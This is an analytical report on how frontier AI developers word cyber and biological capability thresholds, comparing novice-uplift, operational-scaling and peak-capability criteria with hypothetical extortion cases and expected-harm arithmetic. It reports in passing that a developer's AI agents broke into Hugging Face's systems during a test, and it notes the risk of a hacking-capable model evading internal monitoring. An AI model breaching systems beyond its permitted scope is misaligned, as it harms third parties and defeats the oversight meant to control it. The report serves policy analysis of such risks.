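# Novice uplift and operational scaling as criteria for AI capability thresholds

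## What capability thresholds are and two ways to write one

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer sets out how it will manage severe risks from its most capable models. Frontier models are those at or near the limit of what anyone has built. In most frameworks, the developer names in advance certain abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests new models for them, and promises to add protections once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since published one. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have built on the frameworks in writing AI law.

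A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which the developer commits to added safeguards. Safeguards are measures against misuse of the model, theft of the model, or unauthorised action by the model itself. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen inputs and outputs), and check who is asking before it opens up sensitive functions. It also has to protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the other protections. Ordinary users mostly notice the refusals and the access checks. Under Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's general models block most cybersecurity work, and vetted security professionals get one of three tiers of fuller access.

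A developer could also base a threshold on something other than capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the options on behalf of its member developers. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but more of it doesn't always mean more danger. Risk is what matters, but no one can estimate it reliably. Capability is more closely tied to harm than computing power is and easier to test than risk, and it has become the most common basis for thresholds in cybersecurity. It is still a proxy for harm, though, so a lot depends on which capability the developer picks and who it assumes will use it.

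### What follows when a model crosses one

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, a lower one called High and an upper one called Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified what adequate safeguards would be. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

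On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the upper level, Critical, in cybersecurity. Although it had not confirmed this, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. (Google prepares for the same situation with "alert thresholds", which flag a model that may be nearing one of the levels in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).) On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached Critical and described the delays to its development and release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model two days later with stronger safeguards and limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small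 group of testers.

Crossing the threshold therefore led to protection and some delay, but the model still reached the public within four weeks of the first alarm. The halt was partial, since some training continued under stricter controls while other work was paused. The threshold was also only one reason for the halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) ties the slowdown equally to an incident in which the company's own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

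The company that makes the promise also judges whether its condition has been met. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic acknowledged a problem with this arrangement. Its original policy implied that it would pause if it could not put the required protections in place, so declaring a threshold crossed could seriously hurt the company, which gave it a reason not to do so. Anthropic dropped the implied pause in February 2026. This incentive still matters when wording a threshold, because loose wording gives more discretion to the company, which has the most to lose from finding that the threshold has been crossed.

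### Uplift, and what to measure it against

Most thresholds for misuse are based on uplift, meaning the difference a model makes to what a person or group can do. Uplift is measured against a baseline, which is the tools and help the actor would have without the model, such as search engines, textbooks, older software or a knowledgeable friend.

The size of a model's uplift depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models in biology and chemistry with the tools of 2021, before chatbots came into wide use. One of the biological thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon, according to the Frontier Model Forum, counts uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools. With a fixed date, five modest improvements in a row add up to one large uplift. If the baseline moves with the market, each of the same five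 models might look harmless next to the one before, even though an attacker at the end of the series is far better off than one at the start.

In these documents, a novice is a person with basic training and no specialist experience. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate science or engineering degree. A skilled operator can already carry out the harmful operation without the model. Throughput is the number of operations an actor completes in a given time, so attacks that are prepared but never finished don't count. A bottleneck is the step that limits throughput.

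These definitions allow two different thresholds. Under the novice-uplift criterion, a model crosses the threshold when it enables people with only basic training to cause a harm that used to require experts. Under the operational-scaling criterion, a model crosses the threshold when it removes the limits on the number or reach of harmful operations, whoever runs them.

### A student and a crew

In one hypothetical case, a student with a year of computing courses and a grudge could not have attacked anyone without a model. With its help, the student breaks into one small company and extorts money from it. In a second case, five experienced criminals already do this for a living, and a model lets them go from extorting four small companies a month to forty. Their skills and the kind of company they target stay the same.

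The student triggers the novice-uplift criterion by gaining an ability they didn't have before, but doesn't trigger the operational-scaling criterion, because they carried out only one attack after a good deal of effort. The crew triggers only the operational-scaling criterion, because its members could already carry out attacks and now do so against many more companies. A developer who checked only for novice uplift would find nothing to report about the crew, even though thirty-six additional companies were losing money each month.

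Here the scaling criterion applies to the operations of a given actor, which keeps it separate from novice uplift and lets each be checked against evidence. The criterion could also cover the student if it were applied to a whole population, because the student's ignorance also limited the number of attacks in the world. Ten thousand students with one victim each would do more damage than the crew. The Frontier Model Forum lists as unsettled whether uplift should mean the combined effect of many novices or the gain of a single actor who can now attack on a large scale.

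In practice, a model can meet one criterion without meeting the other. A model that needs constant direction from a skilled person might multiply the crew's output without helping the student, in which case a trial with student volunteers would show no uplift. A model that teaches basic skills well could bring the student up to a standard that the crew passed years ago, while adding little to the crew's output. Full automation is likely to meet both criteria, because if a model can run an attack from start to finish without a person, the student needs no skill and the crew no longer depends on its members' working hours.

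### Faster, unblocked, or newly able

The crew's increase from four victims to forty doesn't show how the model helped them. Suppose each attack has three stages: choosing and studying a target, getting into its systems, and negotiating payment. Four members handle the first and last stages, and could manage forty targets a month at either. Only the fifth member can get into the systems, and does so four times a month, so that stage limits the number of attacks.

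If a model makes the crew's study of targets ten times faster, they can prepare four hundred targets a month but still extort only four. The model saves them many hours and perhaps some wages, but they harm no more companies than before. This is productivity-only uplift, a gain in speed or cost on tasks the actor could already do, with no new ability and no bottleneck removed.

With a model that can do the fifth member's work, the crew goes from four victims to forty. At that point, the studying and the negotiating become the limit. The crew already knew how to get into companies of this kind but didn't have enough people who could do it. Removing one bottleneck usually exposes the next, so the size of the gain depends on how much spare capacity the other steps have.

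A third model might give the crew the new ability to break into a large bank whose defences had always kept them out. The number of victims may not rise, and the crew could even attack less often, since the bank takes longer.

These cases are easy to confuse because a report of "ten times faster" could describe any of them. Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Readers pointed out that the text could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) reworded the policy to exclude that reading. In a footnote to the current version, it explains that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. The same distinction between inputs and results applies to the crew's four hundred prepared targets.

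Speeding up tasks and removing a bottleneck are harder to separate than in the example. Suppose a criminal working alone spends twenty hours on each victim, eighteen of them on routine chores. If a model cuts the chores to two hours, the total falls to four and the criminal can attack five times as many companies. The model has only made known tasks faster, but the criminal's own hours were the bottleneck, so the speed-up eased it. Money can have a similar effect over a longer period, if the crew of five spends its savings on hiring a second person who can break in. Whether a speed-up matters therefore depends on how the attacker's work is organized, and finding out requires counting completed operations rather than timing individual tasks.

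### The peak-capability criterion

The bank example suggests another kind of threshold, peak capability, which a model crosses when it can do, alone or with an expert, what few or no attackers could do before. The student's new ability doesn't meet this criterion because thousands of criminals already had it.

OpenAI's two cybersecurity levels follow this division fairly closely. High is an operational-scaling threshold, and Critical is mostly a peak-capability one. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High capability as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and Critical capability as opening unprecedented ones. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. It says Astra reached Critical because, given the right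 tools and access, the model can find and exploit zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

A pure peak-capability test does not depend on the number of attacks or the skill of the user. One expert who uses a model for one unprecedented attack is enough to meet it. A developer that relied on this test alone would miss both the crew, whose forty extortions are ordinary crimes in unusual quantity, and the student, whose single crime is unusual only in who committed it.

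Anyone writing a threshold below that peak still faces two questions. The first is whether the evidence from controlled trials, model tests, account records and documented attacks better supports the novice-uplift criterion or the operational-scaling criterion. The second is whether a model should ever require safeguards if it only makes skilled attackers faster, without removing a bottleneck or giving them new abilities.

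## How developers' frameworks and laws word their thresholds

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually state each threshold in one sentence. For biological and chemical weapons, they mostly use some form of novice uplift as the criterion. For cyberattacks, OpenAI uses scaling, Google now describes only the resulting harm, and Anthropic set no threshold. The table compares the wording in OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google's of April 2026 and Anthropic's policy of July 2026. The security level in Google's rows comes from a scale for protecting model weights that the research organisation RAND devised.

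| Threshold | Actor | What the model must do | Baseline | Harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Novice with a basic technical background | Give meaningful help that enables the novice to create a known threat | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Misuse safeguards before release; tighter security |
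| OpenAI, cyber, High | None named | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | No date given | Same | Same, plus safeguards against the model itself before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle unaided | No date given | Same | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
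| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Nobody, or someone who supplies a goal | Exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems, or plan and run novel attacks | No date given | Same | Same halt |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Low to medium resourced actors | Give uplift in Google's reference scenarios | No generative AI | "Severe", with no figure | Written safety argument before external release; RAND level 2+ |
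| Google, cyber | None named | Give sufficient uplift with high-impact attacks | No generative AI | "Severe", with no figure | Same |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Significantly help them make or obtain weapons, and deploy them | None named | Potentially catastrophic | Keep or improve current protections |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Well-resourced team | Stand in for one of a few leading specialists | For example, the best models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Same protections over more uses; policy proposals |

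### Who the actor is

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all specify a person or group in their thresholds for weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic describe that person or group by training, while Google does so by resources. A virologist on a university salary has little money and a lot of skill, so a model's help to her could count towards Google's level, but she is not a novice under OpenAI's. Help to a wealthy sect with no scientists would be more likely to count towards OpenAI's level than Google's.

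OpenAI's interest in novices has a lot to do with the number of attacks. The risk it lists beside the threshold is that non-state groups would attack more often with known agents. This applies the scaling criterion to a whole population, as in the example of ten thousand students with one victim each. The number of attacks matters to OpenAI in biology too, but the company assumes that a shortage of capable people keeps that number low.

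Anthropic's upper threshold concerns a team that is already capable. The team has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of leading programmes, but it still couldn't build a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. A model crosses the threshold if it can do that specialist's part. The threshold belongs with peak capability because the team gains a weapon it couldn't have made before, although Anthropic's description of this scarce expertise as "currently the primary barrier" sounds a lot like a bottleneck. According to its version history, Anthropic changed this upper end in March 2025, when it added a threshold for models that would substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources, and in May 2026, when it revised the threshold for novel weapons to fit the threat better.

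In cybersecurity, neither OpenAI's framework nor Google's names an actor. OpenAI's High level applies whether the bottleneck belongs to a teenager, a criminal crew or an intelligence service. But OpenAI published a second version of this threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. Tier 2 of that document's three cyber risk tiers repeats the High wording almost exactly and adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations".

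The crew of five fits that description. A student working alone may not, and an intelligence service is too large. A model that only helped large state agencies to run more operations could therefore be High in the Preparedness Framework without reaching Tier 2. OpenAI doesn't define a small organisation, and it may have added the words without meaning to narrow the threshold. When it published the new document, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, so the framework's wording, which names no actor, presumably takes priority.

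### What the model must do in cybersecurity

OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Its two examples are automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, meaning those with decent defences, and automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that are useful in real operations.

How much that matters depends on the word "including", which introduces them. In ordinary English the word introduces examples, so a model could cross the threshold without automating anything. For example, a tool that shortens chores could qualify because it lets the lone criminal who spends eighteen of every twenty hours on them attack five times as many companies. A stricter reader would take the examples as a guide to what OpenAI means by removing a bottleneck, and would not count the tool, since the criminal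 still directs every step himself.

The grammar favours the looser reading, but OpenAI's account of the risk favours the stricter one. It describes the danger that models would upset the balance between attack and defence by "significantly automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 text, reads the threshold strictly and criticises it because AI might massively boost human attackers well before it automates their work, without reaching the threshold.

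On either reading, a speed-up that leaves the bottleneck in place doesn't count. For example, OpenAI's wording doesn't cover help that lets a crew prepare four hundred targets if the crew can still break into only four. The readings differ on speed-ups that ease a bottleneck while a person stays in charge.

The word "hardened" causes another problem, because the crew's victims are small companies, many of them with poor defences. A model that automated the crew's attacks from start to finish, and so multiplied the number of victims by ten, might not fit the illustration about whole operations because its targets were not hardened. It would still fit the main clause if the reader treats the illustrations only as examples.

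The governance framework gives more detail on the cases OpenAI means to leave out. Its lowest tier, Tier 1, includes models that give "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" using known methods. Examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations and advice that helps attackers keep a campaign going for longer. Tier 1 also includes models that give minor uplift to experts in biology and chemistry, or lower barriers for them.

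Tier 2's examples combine scaling up existing attacks with technical novelty in finding and exploiting flaws, the ability to run long stealthy campaigns or short aggressive ones, and enough consistency to spread damage or avoid discovery. If a model needs all of these, forty unoriginal extortions a month would not meet the threshold. They are only examples, so they probably shouldn't override the definition beside them, but an evaluator looking for practical guidance would naturally turn to them.

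### Earlier and later versions of OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI once had a productivity threshold, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The framework used four levels, from Low to Critical, and a model reached Medium in cybersecurity if it made operators more productive on key tasks by a set margin, such as a more than twofold time saving. OpenAI reasoned that the skill to carry out cyberattacks is scarce and generally learned from experience, so a model that could replace or speed up a professional would improve "the quality or quantity of attacks". It also considered less skilled groups, possibly working for states, that rely on purchased tools and known methods.

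OpenAI allowed itself to release any model that scored Medium or lower once safeguards were in place, so it could release a model rated Medium for doubling attackers' speed. In April 2025, OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels, explaining that they had played no operational part in its work. It did not argue that faster attackers were harmless.

The High level in OpenAI's 2023 beta framework depended more on skill than on the number of attacks. A model reached it by producing working demonstrations of high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, or by carrying out a whole operation from a detailed plan. (An exploit is a method of using a software flaw to break in.) OpenAI was already reasoning about bottlenecks, since it expected such exploits to "unblock many" attackers at many levels of skill. In the same table, it called translation, sorting stolen information and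 similar non-programming work a sizable bottleneck for attackers, but it rated models that helped only with this work Low because the skills involved are not very specialised. A model therefore had to replace a scarce skill to reach High in 2023, whereas the 2025 wording might also cover a model that removes a bottleneck of routine, common work, if the number of attacks could rise as a result.

Eight months after the rewrite, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) described High in a way that sounds like the older version. Under that description, a model is High if it can use zero-days to break into well-protected systems remotely, or if it gives people meaningful help with complex and stealthy break-ins at businesses or industrial sites. OpenAI doesn't mention scale in this description. The crew's forty extortions are neither complex nor especially stealthy,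 and they don't need a zero-day.

The blog post is looser about automation. A model that meaningfully assists a human team would qualify even if people made every decision, which partly answers the forum post's objection, though only for sophisticated operations. The blog post doesn't amend the framework, but OpenAI wrote it to explain what it was preparing for, two months before it first treated a model as High. An evaluator who tested only for the skills in the blog post could easily miss a model that added only volume.

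A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal. The 2023 version of the zero-day condition covered all software projects, which no evaluator could have confirmed. OpenAI narrowed it to many critical systems, which made it testable and easier to meet. The forum post still described the level as sounding extremely high. Less than seventeen months after publishing the text, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level.

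OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but did not. On August 18, 2026, it announced that it would develop the framework further, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI assessed Astra against the 2025 conditions. Its November 2026 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers safeguards at each stage from research to release. The 2025 definitions still appear to be in use.

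OpenAI also kept a productivity threshold for AI self-improvement. A model is High in this category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024, even if nobody gains a new ability. OpenAI chose this threshold because such a gain may mean self-improvement is starting to accelerate, and because the company must have invested heavily in safety and security before the next level. At High, it requires tighter security but not misuse safeguards. A company could make the same argument about cyberattacks, treating faster attackers as an early sign of automated ones, but OpenAI hasn't.

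### Google's three ways of describing a cyber threat

Google's cyber level has changed more than OpenAI's. In the first version of Google's framework, from May 2024, one cyber level covered a model that enabled an amateur to carry out severe attacks. The February 2025 version used cost instead, and a model could reach the level by making high-impact attacks about ten times cheaper. That came closer than OpenAI's High level to a productivity threshold with consequences attached. A model might have reached it just by cutting costs to a tenth for an experienced team that could already carry out such attacks.

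The wording of the current version, 3.1, includes neither the amateur nor the factor of ten. A model reaches the level when it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the sum of the harm from each possible outcome, weighted by how likely it is, so the wording covers the student, the crew and the bank robbers if the total is large enough, however the model raised it.

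The wording is so broad that an outsider has almost nothing to check a model against. Google explains that it sets these levels by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and then finding the minimal set of capabilities the model would need. Those capabilities would make a more precise threshold than the published sentence, but the framework doesn't list them for cyberattacks, and it gives no figure for severe harm. Two evaluators could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

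In April 2026 Google added a lower kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, for models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm. It set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but none for cyberattacks. A model that helped criminals commit many ordinary extortions would therefore cross no threshold if the total harm stayed below severe.

### The baseline and the "net new" test

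OpenAI tracks an area of capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. An outcome is net new if it could not be achieved without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". OpenAI says a framework by Meta informed these criteria.

That phrase covers all the hypothetical cases. The student's extortion is new for that actor, and the crew's forty victims are new in scale. If a model only let the crew attack its usual four companies at a tenth of the cost, the result would be new in cost, so productivity-only uplift can pass the test. That outcome would also have to be severe, though, and extorting four companies falls far short of that. Passing the test doesn't trigger any safeguards. OpenAI uses the five tests to decide which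 fields to watch, and the High and Critical levels to determine what it must do about a particular model.

The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable fits operational scaling less well. A single successful attack with a biological weapon clearly meets it. Losses from thousands of small extortions build up over months, giving police, insurers and software companies time to respond. OpenAI evidently thinks large-scale cyber operations can still qualify, since it tracks them.

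The biology threshold also specifies 2021 and adds that the novice has unlimited access to that year's tools. This makes the measured uplift smaller than it would be for a typical beginner, who uses search engines and textbooks far less well than they could. The cyber threshold has no date, only the word "existing" before "bottlenecks". If that means existing at the time of release, the first model to remove a bottleneck crosses the threshold, but the next model, which is just as useful to criminals, doesn't, because the bottleneck is already gone. OpenAI doesn't seem to apply it that way, since it has also assessed later models at High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. Those assessments make more sense with a fixed baseline.

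In a footnote, Google compares all its misuse levels with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's 2023 baseline applies only to novel weapons. For known weapons, Anthropic refers to models that "significantly help" people with basic training, but doesn't state what that help is compared with.

Even with a fixed baseline, the safeguards a framework requires can change. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce it, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's. Google's conditions are looser. The company considers what other public models can do when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may settle for the level of security that other developers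 apply to similar models. Both frameworks therefore let a company reduce its safeguards for a model that is still over the threshold because a competitor's are weaker.

### How much harm, and what the law adds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework aims to prevent very large harms, and OpenAI says its other safety work covers many smaller ones. Anthropic's policy addresses catastrophic risk in the ordinary sense of the word, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and does not define it with a number.

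OpenAI's governance framework uses much lower figures than its Preparedness Framework. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. That dollar figure is hundreds of times lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI publishes the governance framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The document is also a public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

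Even so, OpenAI copied its capability wording from one document to the other with few changes, and the novice threshold in biology is identical. If the amount of harm determined where OpenAI put its thresholds, a definition of harm hundreds of times lower should have made at least one threshold easier to reach. OpenAI seems instead to have first decided which abilities worried it, and to have included the harm figures to justify tracking the field at all.

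The phrase "single incident" affects how the law applies to operational scaling. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to extort $100,000 from each of 10,000 companies. The total is $1 billion, but each extortion is far smaller, so whether the law's figure applies depends on whether a regulator treats the whole campaign as one incident. That would be easier to argue if the group had exploited one flaw in a widely used product than if it had attacked the companies separately over a year. Bombs, pathogens and attacks on power grids don't raise this problem. A legal definition built around one large event therefore fits peak capability and novice uplift with weapons better than it fits operational scaling.

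OpenAI's definition of cyber risk in the same document gives scaling a larger role. It covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks that a model enables by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by significantly increasing the impact that attackers can achieve, for example through automated discovery of flaws or the scaling of attacks. Either novice uplift or operational scaling is therefore enough. The definition for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has the same two alternatives, but its examples do not include attack scaling.

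This definition determines which risks OpenAI has to assess, but OpenAI itself wrote the tiers that determine when a model needs more protection. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) in which the developer likewise compares its risk results with a set of tiers before deciding whether to proceed. METR marks which passages derive from the California law and the European code. Under the code, developers commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, meaning one that goes beyond best practice. A developer could add a productivity threshold but, judging by OpenAI's compliance document, can also leave one out.

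### What the developer has to do

OpenAI requires the same protections against malicious users for biology and cyber models at its High level. For cyber models, it also requires safeguards against the model's own behaviour before large-scale use inside the company, because a model good at breaking into systems might get past the restrictions and monitoring that OpenAI uses to keep track of every other risk. This additional requirement is unrelated to novices or the number of attacks, and would make sense even without criminal misuse.

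A developer can treat a model as over a threshold on less evidence than the wording suggests. OpenAI has sometimes done this without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model was over the threshold. Under this practice, the company needs a good reason to think the bottlenecks remain before it treats a model as below the threshold, so it resolves some of the uncertainty about "including" and "hardened" in favor of caution. This works only if the evaluators are looking for the right bottlenecks.

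Google's response to a misuse level depends partly on who the actor is. Before external release, it prepares a safety case, a written argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. For security, it recommends RAND level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. For weapons, Google explains that the low to medium resourced actors who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be capable of the more serious kinds of theft. It can't use that argument for cyberattacks, because it hasn't named an actor and accepts that well-resourced states might want the model. It still recommends the same level, arguing that automated defence and society's ability to adapt would limit the damage, and that tighter security would hold back innovation too much.

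Anthropic separates what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known chemical and biological weapons, it promises to maintain protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include classifiers, access controls for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards. It expects this to meet its recommendation for the industry. For novel weapons, its plan and its recommendation differ more. Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security close to RAND level 4, which is meant to withstand far stronger attackers. It plans to apply its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise governments on detection and response.

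Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks, so none of these commitments covers them. The company still blocks most cybersecurity work on its general models and checks professionals before giving them more access. These restrictions would apply to a student or a crew whether or not Anthropic had decided that a threshold applied.

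## How novice access and faster operations each raise expected harm

A student who can now attack and a crew that can now attack more often are hard to compare until both appear in the same units. Risk analysts usually choose expected harm, the average harm per year over all the ways the year could go. For deliberate attacks it is the product of four factors:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

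In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply this product to nine kinds of cyberattack for SaferAI, a research organisation that works on measuring AI risk. One is ransomware against small companies, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. For a world without AI, the paper assumes ten criminal groups of about ten experienced people, each group attacking 200 companies a year and succeeding 6.4% of the time. Each success costs the victim about $800,000, mostly for recovery rather than the ransom. That comes to about 128 successful attacks and $102 million in losses a year.

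Because the four factors multiply, a model that raised each by half would multiply expected harm by about five, yet an evaluator who checked them one at a time might not find any of the gains alarming.

### Which factor each criterion tracks

The novice-uplift criterion concerns the number of actors and how likely they are to succeed. A model raises both when it gives a real chance of success to people who were certain to fail, since they previously added nothing to expected harm and probably never tried.

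The operational-scaling criterion tracks successful attempts per actor. A model can raise that number by helping an actor make more attempts, or by making the same 200 attacks succeed twice as often. The peak-capability criterion mostly tracks harm per success, which rises when, for example, a crew moves from attacking small companies to attacking a large bank.

Productivity-only uplift leaves all four factors unchanged, at least at first. The crew that prepares four hundred targets but can break into only four still has four victims. Lower costs can change those factors later, because cheaper attacks make poorer victims worth attacking and may draw in new attackers. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the AI company Magic defines its cyber threshold as a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks. Such a cut raises expected harm tenfold only if money was what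 held attackers back and they keep spending as much as before. If they were short of skilled people or of victims worth attacking, most of the saving becomes profit.

### The limit on a speed-up

Suppose an operation takes one unit of working time, and AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*. The rest of the work still takes 1 − *f*, and the accelerated part now takes *f*/*s*. An attacker who keeps working the same hours therefore completes more operations by a factor of

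1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

This formula is known as Amdahl's law, and computer engineers use it to calculate how much one faster component speeds up a whole machine. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the time per operation falls to 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28, and throughput rises about 3.6 times. If AI makes the same 80% a hundred times faster, throughput rises 4.8 times. Even if that work took no time at all, throughput would rise only fivefold, because the other 20% takes as long as before. The formula also fits the lone criminal who cut eighteen hours of chores to two. He did 90% of the work nine times faster, and the number of victims rose fivefold.

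A tenfold rise in throughput requires AI to speed up more than 90% of the work, however large the speedup. The ceiling disappears only when AI speeds up all of the work (*f* = 1). Throughput then rises by a factor of *s*, until computing power, money or the supply of victims limits it. Extending AI from 80% to 100% of the work therefore matters far more than another tenfold speedup on the 80%, which is a good reason for OpenAI to single out the automation of whole operations in its High level.

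The formula assumes that one person, or several interchangeable people, can use the saved hours for the remaining work. That isn't true of the crew of five, because only one member can break in. The formula also assumes that the attacker wants more victims and that fast work succeeds as often as slow work. For most groups, it therefore gives an upper limit.

### A thousand novices, one crew and an epidemic

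All the numbers in this table are invented. They show how the two kinds of uplift compare when the starting points differ.

| Invented case | Successes a year before | After | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 novices make one cyberattack each a year; their chance of success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| One crew completes 40 intrusions a year; AI speeds up 80% of its work tenfold | 40 | 143 | 103 |
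| 1,000 novices each try once a year to cause an epidemic; their chance of success rises from zero to 0.01% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two skilled people each try once a decade to cause an epidemic, with a 10% chance; AI speeds up 80% of their work tenfold | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

In the cyber cases, the novices' successes rise tenfold and the crew's rise 3.6 times, but the crew adds more than eleven times as many victims as the novices do. An evaluator who reported only the relative increases would rank the two cases in the wrong order. The difference in harm is probably even larger than the difference in victims, because an experienced crew chooses companies that can pay.

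The result depends heavily on how many novices there are. About 11,400 novices, each attacking once a year, would add as many victims as the crew does. There could plausibly be that many online, but there is also more than one crew.

In the epidemic cases the order reverses, and the novices add twice as much as the skilled pair. This happens because few skilled people are willing and they rarely try, so a 3.6-fold increase starts from almost nothing. The size of the catastrophe doesn't change the order by itself, since harm per success multiplies both rows equally, but it does make such small numbers matter. A tenth of a small extortion per year is trivial, but if each epidemic killed a million people, a tenth of an epidemic per year would mean 100,000 expected deaths annually.

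Even 0.05 is a generous estimate for the speed-up, because someone who tries once a decade has enough working hours and is more likely to lack materials or nerve. But with two hundred such people instead of two, the speed-up would again add far more expected harm than novice access. The case for novice uplift in biology therefore depends on willing experts being very rare.

Researchers who ask for forecasts in biology tend to ask about a single event. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how particular model abilities and safeguards would change that chance. Asking for the chance of at least one successful extortion next year would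 be pointless, because one is certain to happen.

### Why cyber harm adds up, and what defenders subtract

Most of the damage from cyberattacks comes from the large number of incidents. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a GovAI report, put the yearly total in the hundreds of billions of dollars, more than ten times the cost of any single incident. They give WannaCry as an example of a very costly incident, with high estimates of $10 billion. A single attack on the scale of a severe epidemic would have to do far more damage than any on record. A report by Matthew van der Merwe, listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, considers a catastrophic attack on the US power grid that blacks out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any grid cyberattack so far.

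Losses spread across many small incidents attract less attention. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant compared them to the cost of earthquakes, which people have come to expect. Forecasting questions can also miss these losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median chance of 62% among experts, and 70% among top forecasters, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The question covers every kind of AI risk, but the word "event" probably excludes damage spread across many separate crimes, such as a hundred thousand extortions.

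Small attacks may each do more harm as they become more numerous. Lukosiute and her co-authors argue that a rise in volume strains defenders and erodes trust in digital services, so the ten-thousandth attack of the year could do more damage than the first.

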